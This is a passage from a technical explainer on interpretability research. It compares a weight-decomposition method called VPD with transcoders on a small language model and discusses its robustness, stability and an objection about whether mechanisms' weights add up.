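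VPD also applies to attention, which the transcoder analyses described earlier hold fixed. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the matrix that determines what each token looks for has substantial weights in several attention heads. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of that matrix had little effect. Together with evidence from individual prompts, this suggests that several heads jointly attend to recent tokens. But the heads are in the same layer, so this isn't an example of a computation spread across layers.

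The clearest group that spans layers has one subcomponent in the second attention layer and two in the third. All three are important mainly on opening angle brackets. On the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 55 percent, which fell to about 2 percent when Bushnaq and colleagues removed either layer's attention output at the last token. The prediction therefore needs both layers, but they seem to work partly in series, because the information the second layer brings forward helps determine where the third layer attends. The case studies don't test whether MLP layers compute any feature in parallel.

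### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with PLTs and CLTs by replacing all four MLP layers of the same model. They first trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match each layer's output. VPD raised the prediction loss less than these transcoders did for a given number of active units. This held whether they counted active units per matrix, per reconstructed MLP output or by their total number of parameters.

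The comparison favored VPD because it trains on the model's predictions, which is also how they scored the methods. They therefore trained new transcoders on the predictions too. Some of these received the original model's activations as input during training, and others received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in prediction loss:

| | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
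|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| PLTs trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

When the objectives matched, VPD no longer had the lowest loss, but unlike the PLTs, it did about equally well on both kinds of input, as a faithful replacement should. The PLTs had apparently learned to compensate for the particular errors that occurred during training. CLTs showed the same pattern.

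VPD's training also exposes it to many kinds of partial removal, which probably explains some of its stability. Each of these transcoders was trained on only one kind of input, so the comparison doesn't show how much training on a mixture would have helped.

The methods also used extra capacity differently. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were live, meaning active at least once per million tokens. (The earlier figure of 10,000 uses a different threshold.) The number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary, and many of the new latents seemed to split up old ones. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, 57 percent of the latents in the smaller PLT had more than one close match in the larger one. In VPD, 2.7 percent of the subcomponents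 in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest.

A steady number of subcomponents doesn't mean that VPD finds the same ones each time. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and matched each unit to the most similar one in another run:

| | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| PLTs trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
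| CLTs trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
| PLTs trained on predictions | 0.44 |
| CLTs trained on predictions | 0.35 |

Whole VPD subcomponents had an average similarity of only 0.28, because the similarity of two subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions. Multiple matches may therefore be rare partly because close matches of any kind are rare. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case different runs could produce different ones.

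The researchers tested interpretability by asking a language model to pick out the one text in a set on which a unit was not active. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on layer outputs, after the researchers excluded importances below 0.1. The subcomponents scored better than transcoders trained on predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed VPD, ran all of these comparisons on one small model. Based on their training settings, VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million. More training might have improved the transcoders.

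### Removals that still break the output

VPD doesn't fully meet its own condition. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far an adversarial search could change the predictions by removing only subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant:

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential to the model's predictions.

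Complete robustness would be too strict a requirement if the network computes in superposition. Suppose 400 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 of noise to an output, at random. The total is typically about 0.2 in size. A search that removes all the negative contributions leaves about 200 positive ones, which add up to about 2. The output then changes a lot, although the network wasn't using any of these circuits.

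To limit this effect, the search in the table must use the same values $r_c$ for all 128 texts in a batch, so it can't adapt them to the noise in each text. The failures at 160 steps and beyond therefore probably reflect real faults in the decomposition as well as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is necessary. They suggest judging it by the removals researchers would actually want to make.

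The compute required may be an obstacle for larger models. The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give. It also processes the whole text at once, including tokens after the one in question, which the model cannot use.

The grouping step is the least developed part. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't carefully tune $\alpha$, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses. Their method also uses only importance at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, which are common in attention. This should matter less for features that MLP layers compute jointly, because those layers act on one position at a time.

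### Whether mechanisms add up

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) question this assumption in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they ask readers to treat with low confidence.

Their main subject is interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only because the features' directions overlap. In the example of three features in a plane, the interference weights are the two coefficients of $-\tfrac12$ in the readout of the first feature. They don't help the network, but a researcher who looks only at the weights could mistake them for a mechanism that lets some features suppress others.

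In an appendix to the note, Olah and colleagues raise the problem for parameter decomposition and mention APD by name. Suppose a network has to double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It can store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number, so that a single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism, two weights of 2 would add up to 4, and with weights of 1 neither mechanism would double its feature. They think that combined weights may sometimes be closer to the maximum of the separate weights than to their sum.

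One could treat the shared weight as a single part used in two computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in one computation when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. The penalty on frequent use favors splitting such subcomponents, but in the doubling example no split would work. Olah and colleagues add that in other arrangements features share weights only partly, which makes it less natural to treat the shared weight as one part.

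Both the promise of the approach and this objection apply to the earlier construction in which 20 layers jointly compute "A and B" for every pair of 1,000 features. Each neuron reads about 100 features, each with a weight of 1. It uses the same weight for A in all of the roughly 99 pairs that A forms with the other features it reads. If each pair had its own mechanism with a weight of 1 for A, those weights would add up to about 99 rather than 1. The input weights therefore can't be divided into one mechanism per pair.

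The output weights can, because about five neurons in each layer read both A and B, and one subcomponent can contain all their connections to the direction for "A and B". The 20 layers would have 20 such subcomponents, all needed on the same tokens, so the grouping step could put them together. VPD would also be less likely to lose these subcomponents than PLTs trained on layer outputs. Each contributes only a twentieth of the feature, but VPD scores the final prediction, which changes if all 20 are missing. The penalty on importance would still be 20 times as high as for a feature written by one layer, and each output matrix would need up to 499,500 subcomponents, about 140 times the most that Bushnaq and colleagues used for any matrix in their language model.
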